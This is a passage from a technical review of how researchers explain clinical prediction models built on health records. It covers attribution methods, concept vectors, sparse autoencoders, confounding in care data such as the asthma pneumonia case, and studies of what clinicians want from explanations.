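In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) adapted GPT-2, an early language model, to disease histories. They trained their model, Delphi-2M, which has 2.2 million parameters, on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants. Its input is the first occurrence of each diagnosis and the patient's age at the time, plus sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. They also insert "no event" tokens about once every five years so that the model can update its estimates during long healthy periods.

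Delphi-2M gives a daily rate for death and for each of more than 1,000 diseases. Suppose the rate is 0.0001 for heart failure and 0.0009 for everything else combined. These add up to 0.001, so the expected wait for the next event is 1/0.001 = 1,000 days, and that event has a 10% chance of being heart failure. The AUC within age and sex groups averaged 0.76 across diseases for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead.

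Shmatko and colleagues first explain Delphi-2M with a two-dimensional map of its embeddings. Diagnoses cluster by ICD-10 chapter, although the model never received the chapters. This is better evidence of learning than GRAM's map, which showed a hierarchy that GRAM had received as input. Both types of diabetes also appear near the eye and nerve diseases they cause, which belong to other chapters.

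They then use SHAP to measure how each past diagnosis changes the predicted rates. In one participant, a series of digestive diseases raised the estimated rate of pancreatic cancer 19-fold. Across the validation data, a cancer diagnosis raised the estimated risk of death for years, while the effect of sepsis faded quickly. A conventional survival analysis showed the same pattern, so this explanation has support beyond looking reasonable to a doctor.

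The SHAP effects were often symmetrical, so that if disease A raised the predicted rate of disease B, B raised the predicted rate of A by a similar amount. Shmatko and colleagues attribute this to the embeddings, which place diagnoses that occur around the same time close together. Delphi-2M uses one embedding table both to read past diagnoses and to score future ones, so the embedding map and the SHAP scores are not independent evidence. The researchers warn against interpreting either as showing cause and effect.

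Some clusters also reflect where the data came from. UK Biobank combines questionnaires, family-doctor records, hospital records and registries, and not every source covers every participant. For diseases recorded only in hospitals, Delphi-2M predicted rates about ten times higher, on average, in people who already had another hospital diagnosis. Two diseases can therefore be close on the map because hospitals record both.

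In *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026) trained a larger-scale model, BERT-LER, on about half of a dataset covering 75 million patients. Its inputs are diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests, with each test result sorted into one of ten bands. They explained its predictions with integrated gradients and compared the highest-scoring tokens with known risk factors.

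BERT-LER predicted which patients would lose control of their asthma with an AUC of 0.682, compared with 0.593 for RETAIN, but it had the advantage of first training on tens of millions of other patients. The gap still helps explain why researchers now try to interpret transformers after training instead of choosing a model like RETAIN, whose score splits exactly into contributions from codes.

The asthma explanation also shows the limits of scoring tokens. Albuterol, a common reliever inhaler, appears under several drug codes, which Du and colleagues advise interpreting together. In another task, hydroxyurea, a drug for cancer and blood disorders, pushed predictions strongly towards anaemia, a link they found little support for in the literature. But doctors often prescribe hydroxyurea for sickle-cell disease, which causes anaemia, so the token may have been a marker for those patients.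 A list of tokens can't show whether the model has learned a concept such as "sickle-cell disease" or only a link between one drug and one result.

### Testing for a concept by name

Mincu and colleagues looked for a concept in a network's internal activity, the list of numbers that a layer computes for a patient at a given time. They adapted testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method from image recognition.

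A researcher chooses a concept, such as treatment with antibiotics, and collects examples of patients with and without it. The researcher runs both groups through the trained network, stores the activity of one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the groups using only these stored numbers. If it does clearly better than classifiers trained on shuffled labels, the layer contains information about the concept. The classifier's weights, scaled to length one, give the concept's direction, v.

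The method then computes two scores for each patient. The presence score measures whether the layer's activity has moved in the concept's direction, v. It equals d · v / |d|, where d is the change in activity over the past day and |d| is the length of d. The influence score measures whether moving further in that direction would change the predicted risk. It equals g · v, where g is the gradient of the risk with respect to the layer's activity.

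Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and the direction for "infection" is v = (0.6, 0.8). A patient's activity changes by d = (2, 1), so the presence score is 2.0/2.24 = 0.89, close to the maximum of 1. If the gradient is (0.10, −0.05), the influence score is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02. The network represents the infection clearly but hardly uses it for this prediction, since a small step in the direction of infection would raise the risk by only 0.02 per unit.

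Mincu and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 artificial time series for which the right answer was known. Two hidden concepts each changed five of the ten inputs and determined a separate outcome. As expected, only the concept that determined an outcome had an influence score clearly above zero for that outcome.

They then applied the method to a recurrent network that used MIMIC-III data to predict acute kidney injury within 48 hours, with an AUC of 0.798. The kidney injury concept had a positive influence score, as expected, since it is almost the same as the outcome. The antibiotics concept, a stand-in for bacterial infection, also had a positive score, although its classifiers were only 61–65% accurate.

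The third concept was treatment with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which can damage the kidneys. The researchers compared patients with kidney injuries who had received these drugs beforehand with those who had not. The network's activity separated the groups better than chance, but the influence score was small. Shortly before the injury, patients who had not taken the drugs had similar presence scores to those who had, so the direction was not specific to the painkillers.

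The classifiers found no reliable direction for the patient's sex, which was not among the network's inputs. Mincu and colleagues point out that the classifiers may have missed one because the examples were too varied or came from the wrong time window. They also warn about confirmation bias, because a user can keep adjusting the examples until the desired concept appears.

*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) used hospital discharge summaries to locate clinical concepts inside language models, and concluded that the models causally use these concepts. The summaries are text in which a doctor may have named the concept. In a coded history, a model may instead have to infer a state such as worsening heart failure from diagnoses, tests and drugs.

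### How a sparse autoencoder finds concepts nobody named

With TCAV, researchers can find only the concepts they think to test. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions from the model's internal activity, and researchers try to name them afterwards. Training the autoencoder does not change the original model.

Researchers run the model on many records and store the activity, h, at one layer for every token. The autoencoder's encoder scores every feature in the dictionary and keeps only the K largest scores:

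z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc, K).

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activity from those few features:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The W terms are matrices of learned weights and the b terms are lists of constants. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ.

For example, suppose h is (3.2, 4.1) and the dictionary contains the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder takes the dot product of h with each direction, the scores are 3.2, 4.1 and 5.2. With K = 1, only C stays active, and the decoder produces 5.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16), which is close to h. If C is usually active at tokens for insulin and high blood sugar, a researcher might name it "poorly controlled diabetes".

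Researchers hope each feature will stand for one concept, even where a single coordinate of the model's activity mixes several. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it rewards only an accurate reconstruction from a few features.

### What FlatASCEND's features respond to

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, applied this method to FlatASCEND, a transformer with 14.5 million parameters that generates possible continuations of a patient's coded history. Each token is a complete event, such as a troponin result in the top fifth of values. They trained a separate autoencoder at each of ten points between the model's input and output. Each autoencoder represented 384 numbers using 16 active features out of 3,072.

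The features changed greatly between layer 0, the input, and layer 6. These figures come from INSPECT, a dataset of 19,000 outpatients.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features that respond to only one kind of token | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of token kinds per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features confined to one category, such as drugs or laboratory tests | 85.3% | 4.4% |

Sainsbury and colleagues interpret this as a progression from individual codes to clinical concepts. But INSPECT's vocabulary has only 220 kinds of token, so an average layer-6 feature responds to about one in seven of them. At this layer, 92.2% of features drew more than half of their activity from a single category, but the categories are broad. A feature that combined sodium, cholesterol and troponin results would count as coherent because all three are laboratory tests.

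Attention mixes information between tokens, even in an untrained transformer, so a feature that is active at a sodium result may also reflect a diagnosis from the previous week. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of language and describes settings in which features from randomised models scored about as well on interpretability measures as those from trained ones. Running the same counts on an untrained FlatASCEND would show how much of the tenfold rise comes from learning.

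Some individual features are easy to interpret. In MIMIC-IV, feature 2187 responds most often to a high level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. But high troponin accounts for only 30% of its activity, and the feature also responds to a high white-cell count and electrolyte replacement, so "heart damage" would be an incomplete label. Among layer 6 features, it was the strongest single predictor of death.

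Feature 696 responds to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, a combination used to sedate intensive-care patients on ventilators. It groups these drugs by their shared purpose, which a list of individual drug codes or a drug classification might not do. Sainsbury and colleagues chose these examples from features with high category scores, so they don't show what a typical feature looks like.

### Most features do not recur

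The researchers trained the autoencoders with three random seeds and paired the most similar features from different runs. They counted a feature as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 in every comparison. Only 21% of layer-6 features met this standard, compared with 42% at layer 0 and 20% at layer 9.

In the earlier retraining tests, attention changed when researchers trained a new network. Here the instability appears to come from the autoencoder alone, because directions from two separately trained transformers can't be compared directly, just as embeddings from two hospitals can't.

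The low share at layer 0 is surprising, since those features are close to single tokens. One reason may be that the dictionary has 3,072 features for only 220 kinds of token, so there are many ways to divide the same token among several features. A feature that does not recur may therefore still describe something real. But another run might not contain feature 2187, so a hospital could not treat it as a stable marker of risk. For this reason, Sainsbury and colleagues call individual features illustrative.

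### What the sparse features lose

Sainsbury and colleagues also tested how much medical information the features retain. They averaged each patient's layer-6 features over the record and used logistic regression to predict death from these averages. For comparison, they did the same with the dense activity (the original 384 numbers) and with simple token counts. The AUCs are below.

| Data used | Sparse features | Dense activity | Token counts |
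|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| MIMIC-IV, full stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| eICU, full stay | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| INSPECT, first year, deaths within three years | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| INSPECT, full record | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |

The sparse features perform best on every dataset when the full record is used, but the dense activity performs best every time with the safer time windows. The full record leaks the outcome through events such as comfort-care orders and the withdrawal of treatment. The researchers mention removing the death token only from the token counts, so the scores for the sparse features and the dense activity may reflect even more direct leakage.

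The sparse features do especially poorly on MIMIC-IV, where counting tokens predicts death better without any neural network. The loss is small on eICU, a database from 208 hospitals. The INSPECT comparison includes only 41 deaths, so its exact figures are uncertain.

The autoencoder computes its sparse features from the dense activity, so they can't add any information to it. They can only make that information easier for a simple classifier to use. The full-stay results suggest that sparse features do this well for obvious events such as comfort care, but this helps little with early prediction.

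Sainsbury and colleagues also argue that sparse features suit events such as death, while dense activity suits quantities such as length of stay. On INSPECT's full records, the dense activity explained 67% of the variation in length of stay, compared with only 13% for the sparse features. When the researchers raised the number of active features from 16 to 128, the sparse features predicted length of stay worse than always guessing the average. They take this as evidence that the sparse features specialise in events. But 128 active features should preserve more of the original activity than 16, so the regression may have overfitted the extra detail.

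### An attempt to edit the model's response to warfarin

The strongest evidence that a model uses a feature would come from changing the feature and seeing the output change as expected. Sainsbury and colleagues tried this with warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Doctors monitor it with the INR, a blood test whose result rises as clotting slows. When FlatASCEND generates continuations for patients on warfarin, their INR tends to rise. A companion study examined this and other drug effects.

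The researchers chose features that respond to high INR results and switched them off. If the model uses these features to connect warfarin with INR, switching them off should shrink the simulated rise. They repeated the test with 10 to 20 random feature sets of the same size.

One way to switch a feature off is to remove it from z and give the model the rebuilt activity, ĥ. Because ĥ is never a perfect copy, using it changes the activity even when no feature is edited. In the earlier example, (3.2, 4.1) becomes (3.12, 4.16). Sainsbury and colleagues therefore also subtracted only the feature's own contribution from the original activity. Switching off C then gives (3.2, 4.1) − (3.12, 4.16) = (0.08, −0.06), and editing nothing leaves the activity unchanged. This "delta" method reduced the background noise about 86-fold.

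The table shows how much each edit changed the effect of warfarin on INR. A negative number means that the effect shrank, as expected.

| Edit | INR features | Random features, average | Random features, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, rebuilt activity | +0.034 | +0.011 | −0.09 to +0.09 |
| Layer 6, delta | −0.010 | +0.037 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| Layer 9, delta | −0.039 | −0.022 | −0.06 to +0.01 |
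| Layer 9, delta with a stronger edit | −0.140 | −0.055 | −0.14 to +0.02 |

None of the four results was formally significant, because none fell strictly outside the range for random features. Sainsbury and colleagues call the results suggestive because the INR features had a larger effect than the random average in three of the four tests. But one of those three is the first row, where the effect of warfarin grew instead of shrinking. Twenty random sets were also too few for a convincing result, since even an effect more extreme than all of them would have a one-sided p-value of 1/21, or just under 0.05.

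Even a clearer result would leave room for doubt. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a language-model experiment in which an edit changed the answer by activating a route that the model did not normally use. A model may also use a feature but have another route that takes over when researchers switch the feature off, so the warfarin experiment doesn't rule out that FlatASCEND uses its INR features.

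### Building medical structure into the features

Yeo and colleagues obtained better results by designing the features to resemble clinical events. Their autoencoder works on models that read 48 hours of intensive-care measurements rather than lists of billing codes. Each of its 1,280 features combines a few variables and has up to four time windows. One feature combines rising markers of kidney damage with falling urine output.

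A second network, the selector, picks the features that matter for each patient's prediction. Yeo and colleagues turned its choices into scores for individual measurements. They then ran removal tests on five models, replacing the highest-scoring measurements with the patient's nearest other value for the same variable, which keeps the altered record more realistic than deletion. Their method had the largest effect on four of the five models, scoring 0.097 on one of them, compared with 0.062 for the best alternative. It did badly on the fifth model, scoring 0.016 against 0.071.

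The comparison somewhat favours the researchers' method, because they trained the selector on a similar task, choosing features that reproduce the prediction on their own and change it when removed. Methods such as integrated gradients receive no such training. A separate test gives more direct evidence that the features matter. When the researchers switched off the 26 features the selector ranked highest, the predicted risk of death changed by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with 10 when they removed features in random order.

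The features are readable largely because Yeo and colleagues designed them to be. Training penalises a feature for combining variables from different organ systems. When the researchers removed the time windows and this organisation by organ system, faithfulness hardly changed, but a measure of how well features were confined to one system fell from 92% to 37%. A feature that contains only kidney measurements is therefore weak evidence that the original model has a separate concept for the kidneys.

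Four clinicians rated 30 of the feature labels, which a language model had written, and gave them average scores between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. Some features still contain odd combinations. One that represents severe acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood, includes a type of insulin, perhaps because many of the patients had diabetes. Another, which represents stable blood pressure, gives weight to a heart-failure marker, although none of the example patients had been tested for it.

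Across random seeds, 77% of matched features shared at least two of their three main variables. This can't be compared directly with FlatASCEND's 21%, because the test was different and easier, and the organ-system penalty helped. Across patients, the strengths of matched features had an average correlation of only 0.41. Two runs can therefore produce features with nearly the same label that respond strongly to different patients.

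### Do the concepts predict disease elsewhere?

In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether features from sparse autoencoders could help discover new signs of disease. They used abdominal scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, not coded histories. They tested 4,285 features against 141 diseases that began one to four years later, or 604,185 pairs. After a strict correction for the number of tests, they found 4,463 significant associations involving 397 features.

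The researchers then applied the same features to patients they had held back. They confirmed 69% of the associations in a second group from the original site, 74% at another site, and 55% at a third, where they could test only scans and reports. One feature that represents liver cirrhosis predicted liver cancer at every site, consistent with the well-established link between the two diseases.

This is a much stronger test of medical value than checking whether a label looks sensible. It shows that features can stay informative about future disease at another hospital, but not that the original models use them to make predictions. Holland and colleagues kept the autoencoders fixed when they moved to new patients, so their replication rates don't show whether autoencoders trained with another random seed would find the same 397 features.

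## When the explanation describes the care system and not the disease

An explanation can match the model, stay stable when the model is retrained and still mislead a doctor about the disease, because the codes in a record are by-products of care. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) point out in *Biases in electronic health record data* that a diabetes code gives the date of diagnosis, not the date the disease began. A raised white-cell count does not appear in the record until someone orders the test. A model trained on such data learns the habits of doctors, coders and clinics along with the biology, and a faithful explanation mixes them together.

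### The timing of a test and its result

Agniel and colleagues measured how well these habits predict survival. They studied 669,452 patients who had visited two Boston hospitals in one year, 2005–2006, and used the hospitals' records to check who was alive three years later. For each of 272 kinds of laboratory test, they picked one of each patient's tests at random. They predicted survival from the result and, separately, from the timing: the hour, the day of the week and, where possible, the time since the previous test of that kind. Every model also included age, sex and race.

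Whether a patient had a test, regardless of the result, was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 kinds of test. Patients who had the test were usually less likely to survive, but for 22 kinds they were more likely to. These 22 included cholesterol tests, which doctors order at routine check-ups. When the researchers used pairs of consecutive tests, the timing or the result improved the prediction of survival for 174 kinds, and for 118 of those the timing predicted better than the result.

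Patients with a normal white-cell count at 4 am had a lower three-year survival rate (85.4%) than patients whose count at 4 pm was abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). Doctors seldom take blood at 4 am from someone who is well. Whether the patient was staying in hospital explained only part of the difference.

These models were deliberately crude, and each used only one kind of test. When they used a single test instead of a pair, the test result was the best single predictor for 106 kinds of test and the hour of the test was best for 104, so much of timing's advantage seems to come from the interval between tests. Some blood values also vary naturally over the day. Agniel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the timing of diagnosis codes predicted relatively little, so the 118 out of 174 may not hold for models that read only billing codes.

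Researchers have mistaken hospital routine for biology before. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a 24-hour pattern in the glucose levels of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work showed that the pattern came at least partly from more frequent testing of sicker patients.

The length of a record is also informative. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Those whose illness was a constant threat to life had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients, and 6.85 times as many with medication orders. A model that adds up a patient's visits can therefore detect severe illness from the number of codes alone. Most attribution methods don't score record length separately, so they divide its effect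 among the codes in the record.

Some of the patterns the models displayed also describe health services. One Deepr motif contains a clotting disorder, a spontaneous birth and "outcome of delivery". The last two appear together because coders add the outcome to the mother's record after a birth. In the dialysis motif, the procedure and the diagnosis code record the same treatment, and the gap of under a month may just reflect the clinic's timetable. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly count treatments that occur together as motifs, so these patterns fit their definition, even though they reveal little about disease. FlatASCEND's sedation feature likewise reflects a treatment rather than the illness that made it necessary.

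### How asthma came to look protective

The best-known case began in the mid-1990s, when an American project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that a rule-learning system produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would have withheld the care that kept their death rate low.

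A neural network was the most accurate model in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still judged it too risky to use on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell what else the network had learned.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of these patients with a model that people can read in full:

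log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j).

Each f_j is a curve that shows how one feature changes the risk, and each f_ij is a heat map for a pair of features. The model's AUC was 0.858, slightly above the 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these other conditions also received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract, suggests that the network of the 1990s had learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-learning system had produced no such rules.

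The curves are faithful explanations because they are the model. But none of the 46 inputs records treatment, so no attribution can show the intensive care that explains the asthma curve. Other curves may also reflect the care system. The model predicts a lower risk for patients who never had a particular kidney test, presumably because doctors don't order it for people who look healthy. Predicted risk also jumps at age 67, which Caruana and colleagues tentatively link to retirement and changes in health insurance, and again at 86, perhaps because doctors treat very old patients differently.

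### Confounding by indication

Intensive care made asthma look safe, but treatments often look dangerous because doctors give them to people who are already at high risk. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for prescribing a drug also affects the outcome. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients.

| | Given the drug | Died | Not given the drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
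| Severely ill | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 50 | 1 (2%) | 450 | 18 (4%) |
| All | 450 | 121 (27%) | 550 | 58 (11%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups, yet patients who receive it die about two and a half times as often. If the record doesn't show how ill each patient was, a well-trained model will predict a risk of 0.27 with the drug code and 0.11 without it. A faithful attribution will show the drug code adding 16 percentage points to the predicted risk. The removal test will confirm this, because deleting the code lowers the prediction by exactly that amount. Retraining with a new seed will give the same result.

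In a second hypothetical hospital, everyone is equally ill and the drug raises the death rate from 11% to 27%. Its records would contain the same bottom row, so training would produce the same model and the same explanation. No attribution method can distinguish the two hospitals, because it uses only the model. To distinguish them, researchers would need a randomised trial, or severity records good enough to compare equally ill patients.

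RETAIN's medication chart is therefore weak evidence about what the drugs do. The two heart-rhythm drugs that Choi and colleagues added to one patient's record may well protect the heart, as they suggested. But the model would also predict a lower risk if patients who receive these drugs tend to have attentive cardiologists, or an irregular heartbeat that was caught early.

### A test with known answers

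Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *FlatASCEND*, tried a similar edit on 500 patients for each of ten comparisons, most of which had a known medical answer. They cut each MIMIC-IV history at a treatment decision, inserted one drug into one copy and an alternative into the other, and had the model generate hundreds of continuations of each. They then compared either deaths or laboratory values, which the model sorts into five bands. A change of +0.1 means the laboratory value ended up a tenth of a band higher on average.

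| Drug and outcome | Change | Expected | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin, clotting time (INR) | +0.052 | Rise | Right |
| Steroids, glucose | +0.119 | Rise | Right |
| Diuretics, potassium | −0.040 | Fall | Right |
| Furosemide instead of spironolactone, potassium | −0.061 | Fall | Right |
| Vasopressors, deaths | +6.9 points | Rise, as sicker patients get them | Right as an association |
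| Statins in sepsis, deaths | −0.4 points | No benefit in a trial | Right as an association |
| Insulin, glucose | +0.104 | Fall | Wrong |
| Anticoagulants as a class, INR | −0.011 | Rise | Wrong |
| Steroids in sepsis, deaths | +1.4 points | Fall | Wrong |
| Statins, glucose | +0.012 | No change | Wrong |

Four of the ten results matched a known drug mechanism. Sainsbury and colleagues count two more as correct, but only because they match how doctors prescribe. For example, doctors give vasopressors, which raise dangerously low blood pressure, to patients who are close to death. Sainsbury and colleagues are generous in counting the result for statins in sepsis as correct, since the effect is statistically significant but tiny, and they count the same kind of effect as wrong for statins and glucose.

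Even the four successes are only modest evidence. In six comparisons, the drug should move a blood value in a known direction, and coin tosses would get at least four of the six right about a third of the time. The researchers also report 20 correct directions out of 26 in a pooled analysis. That result is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.003), but the analysis counts some drug–outcome pairs more than once, and many of the effects are close to zero.

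Insulin lowers glucose, but the model associates it with higher glucose because doctors prescribe it to people whose glucose is high. This false effect (+0.104) is almost as large as the real effect of steroids (+0.119), and both are statistically significant. A reader who didn't already know the pharmacology couldn't tell from these numbers which effect is real.

Sainsbury and colleagues looked for a difference between genuine and false drug effects by shuffling the earlier events in each patient's history. This halved the effects of steroids and diuretics but left the false effect of insulin unchanged, which they take as evidence that the model uses clinical context only for the genuine effects. This would be very useful if it held generally, but so far it rests on three comparisons with 200 patients each, only one of them confounded, and the insulin effect in this smaller test was less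 than half its size in the main one. There is also no obvious reason why a false effect caused by confounding should be independent of context, since doctors prescribe the drug because of the patient's condition.

### Coding habits, missing codes and race

The same study indicates how much of a model's knowledge is specific to the hospital it was trained on. Sainsbury and colleagues ran FlatASCEND, trained on records from one Boston hospital, on intensive-care records from 208 other hospitals. Diagnoses made up 1.5% of the events in the Boston data and 18.1% in the new data. The patients did not differ twelvefold in how many diseases they had, so most of this gap must come from how the databases record diagnoses.

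On the new records, the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next event, rose from 6.3 to 776. The model's vocabulary has 220 event types, so guessing uniformly at random would give a perplexity of 220. About half an hour of further training on the new records lowered it to 27.4. An explanation of the original model would have described Boston's record-keeping as much as its patients.

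Missing codes can bias a comparison in favor of one treatment. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives the example of two fluids for sepsis, albumin and the cheaper crystalloids. Because albumin costs more, patients who receive it are more likely to get a billing code for sepsis, while only the most severe cases treated with crystalloids get the code. A study that selects patients by that code will compare ordinary albumin patients with very sick crystalloid patients, which will make albumin look better than it is.

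In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) compared a simple electronic selection of pneumonia patients with a carefully reviewed one. The two were similar overall, but mistakes in a minority of cases substantially changed the measured death rate.

Gaps in laboratory data also carry information. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that fills in missing blood values before predicting complications. Even after this step, the model has partial access to the pattern of tests doctors ordered, so its input still reflects what they suspected.

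Embeddings may also encode a patient's demographics. FlatASCEND receives no race or ethnicity codes, but a model could still infer race or ethnicity from other codes. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), simple classifiers recovered race from embeddings of chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.68 to 0.78, depending on the model. For health records, *Can we generate portable representations for clinical time series data using LLMs?* (2026) reports that embeddings of summaries written by a language model generally carried weaker or unchanged signals of age and sex, compared with embeddings of the numerical data. Race and insurance matter more here because both can affect which tests and treatments a patient receives.

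Equal accuracy across groups would not show that a model ignores race, even if it were measured on thousands of deaths. In their work on sparse features, Sainsbury and colleagues found AUCs for death of 0.875 for white patients, 0.913 for Black patients and 0.861 for Hispanic patients, but the last two figures are based on 28 and 10 deaths. A more direct test would look for a direction in the embeddings that represents race or insurance status, as Mincu and colleagues did for the patient's sex, and then check whether changing the embeddings along that direction alters the prediction.

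### Finding shortcuts, and keeping some of them

The asthma case is also the best argument for explanations. The accuracy score did not reveal the problem, and it would have been slightly worse without the dangerous rule. People found the rule because they could read a model. Caruana and colleagues could then repair their model by setting the asthma curve to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. A deep network has no curve like this to edit, and if a hospital deleted the asthma code and retrained, the network could recover much of the pattern from wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are also among the 46 inputs.

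This kind of detection depends on surprise. The asthma rule stood out because doctors know that asthma is bad for the lungs. RETAIN's medication result matched what doctors expect, so it drew no suspicion, although confounding could have produced it just as easily. Detection is also harder when a model is large. Caruana and colleagues built a second readable model, for readmission within 30 days, with more than 4,000 terms. Instead of discussing the full model, they showed the top six terms for each of three patients.

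Care signals can also be useful, as in that second model, whose strongest predictors were counts of recent visits. One patient with a predicted risk of 0.93 had been an inpatient 19 times in the previous 12 months. This history reveals little about the disease, but it helps predict who will come back, which is useful to a hospital arranging follow-up calls or planning beds. A very large number of outpatient visits lowered the predicted risk, because many of these patients were on dialysis and already saw staff once or twice a week. Agniel and colleagues found that for 56 of 70 tests, the timing of the test predicted readmission better than its result. They argue that researchers should model such signals openly instead of treating them as noise, because a test ordered at 4 am reflects a doctor's judgement that may not appear anywhere else in the record.

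Whether such a signal is safe to use depends on whether acting on the prediction changes the care that produced it. Reserving a bed for a frequent visitor does not change that care, but sending an asthma patient home removes the care that kept the patient's risk low. A harmless signal can also become misleading when hospital routines change, even if the model stays the same. Hospitals often collect routine blood samples early in the morning so that the results are ready for the doctors' rounds. If a hospital moved that collection to 4 am, a model that had learned to associate blood tests at that hour with high risk would raise the estimated risk of every patient on the ward.

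## Studies with clinicians: do the explanations help?

If a model raised the estimated risk of every patient who had blood taken at 4 am, an explanation might help doctors catch the mistake, but only if they looked at the explanation, understood it and acted on it. Tests on models and records can't show whether doctors do this. Researchers have therefore interviewed clinicians to learn what they want, had them rate explanations to learn how plausible they seem, and compared their decisions with and without explanations. Only the comparison of decisions can show whether an explanation is useful.

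### What clinicians say they want

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The interviewers asked the intensive-care clinicians to imagine an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest they had not suspected, and the emergency clinicians to imagine a tool that ranked a patient who looked well as high-risk.

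The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their decisions, for instance to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which variables had driven a prediction, both for individual patients and for patients in general, and they wanted those variables to fit the medical evidence. They would accept an inaccurate model if they understood why it was inaccurate, for example because it lacked part of a patient's history. They also wanted to know how certain each prediction was, and some suggested that the model should report only highly certain predictions, because they already receive too many alarms.

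Clinicians found other kinds of explanation less appealing. They thought seeing similar past patients might help with a diagnosis, but not in an emergency. Tonekaboni and colleagues add that highlighting a patient's age is useless if doctors would do the same thing at any age. Clinicians in intensive care wanted to see which change in the patient's condition had led to the prediction. Tonekaboni and colleagues list RETAIN among the methods that could show this, but warn that its attention weights may be inconsistent.

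These opinions are about hypothetical tools and come from clinicians at one children's hospital who already knew about machine learning. They also said they would keep using a tool only if it repeatedly proved right about their own patients, and an explanation cannot give them that experience.

Clinicians want explanations to show variables that fit the medical evidence, but a developer can meet this demand by choosing whichever explanation method produces the most familiar risk factors, whether or not the model relies on them.

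Explanations are still in demand. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an evaluation with cardiovascular professionals, describes the lack of explanations as one of the main barriers to using AI in clinical practice.

### Rating the highlights

In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) asked a physician to rate explanations from CAML, a network that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to discharge summaries. CAML computes separate attention weights for each code, so the phrase with the most attention can serve as that code's explanation.

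The physician saw 100 predicted codes, each with four snippets from the summary. Each snippet was a four-word phrase with five words on either side. He marked the snippets that adequately explained the code, and could mark some as highly informative, without knowing which method had produced which snippet.

| How the snippet was chosen | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
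| Similarity to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression coefficients | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network with max-pooling | 36 | 13 |

The method in the second row searches the summary for the phrase that best matches the code's description. It doesn't use a network, so it would return the same snippet whichever network had made the prediction. It can't explain how any of them reached its answer, yet it scored about as well as attention. A good rating therefore shows only that a snippet is plausible. The physician judged whether the snippet justified the code, and had no way of knowing whether CAML had used it.

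Mullenbach and colleagues point out that description matching had an unfair advantage, because they left out cases where the summary shared no words with the description. This happens for about 12% of the code assignments in the test data.

A faithful explanation can also get a poor rating. For the code "systolic heart failure", the physician preferred the logistic regression's snippet, which mentioned systolic dysfunction on a recent heart ultrasound. CAML's snippet was about a leaking heart valve, and he did not mark it as informative. If CAML did rely on the valve, its snippet correctly explained a questionable prediction, and a doctor checking the code would have needed to see it.

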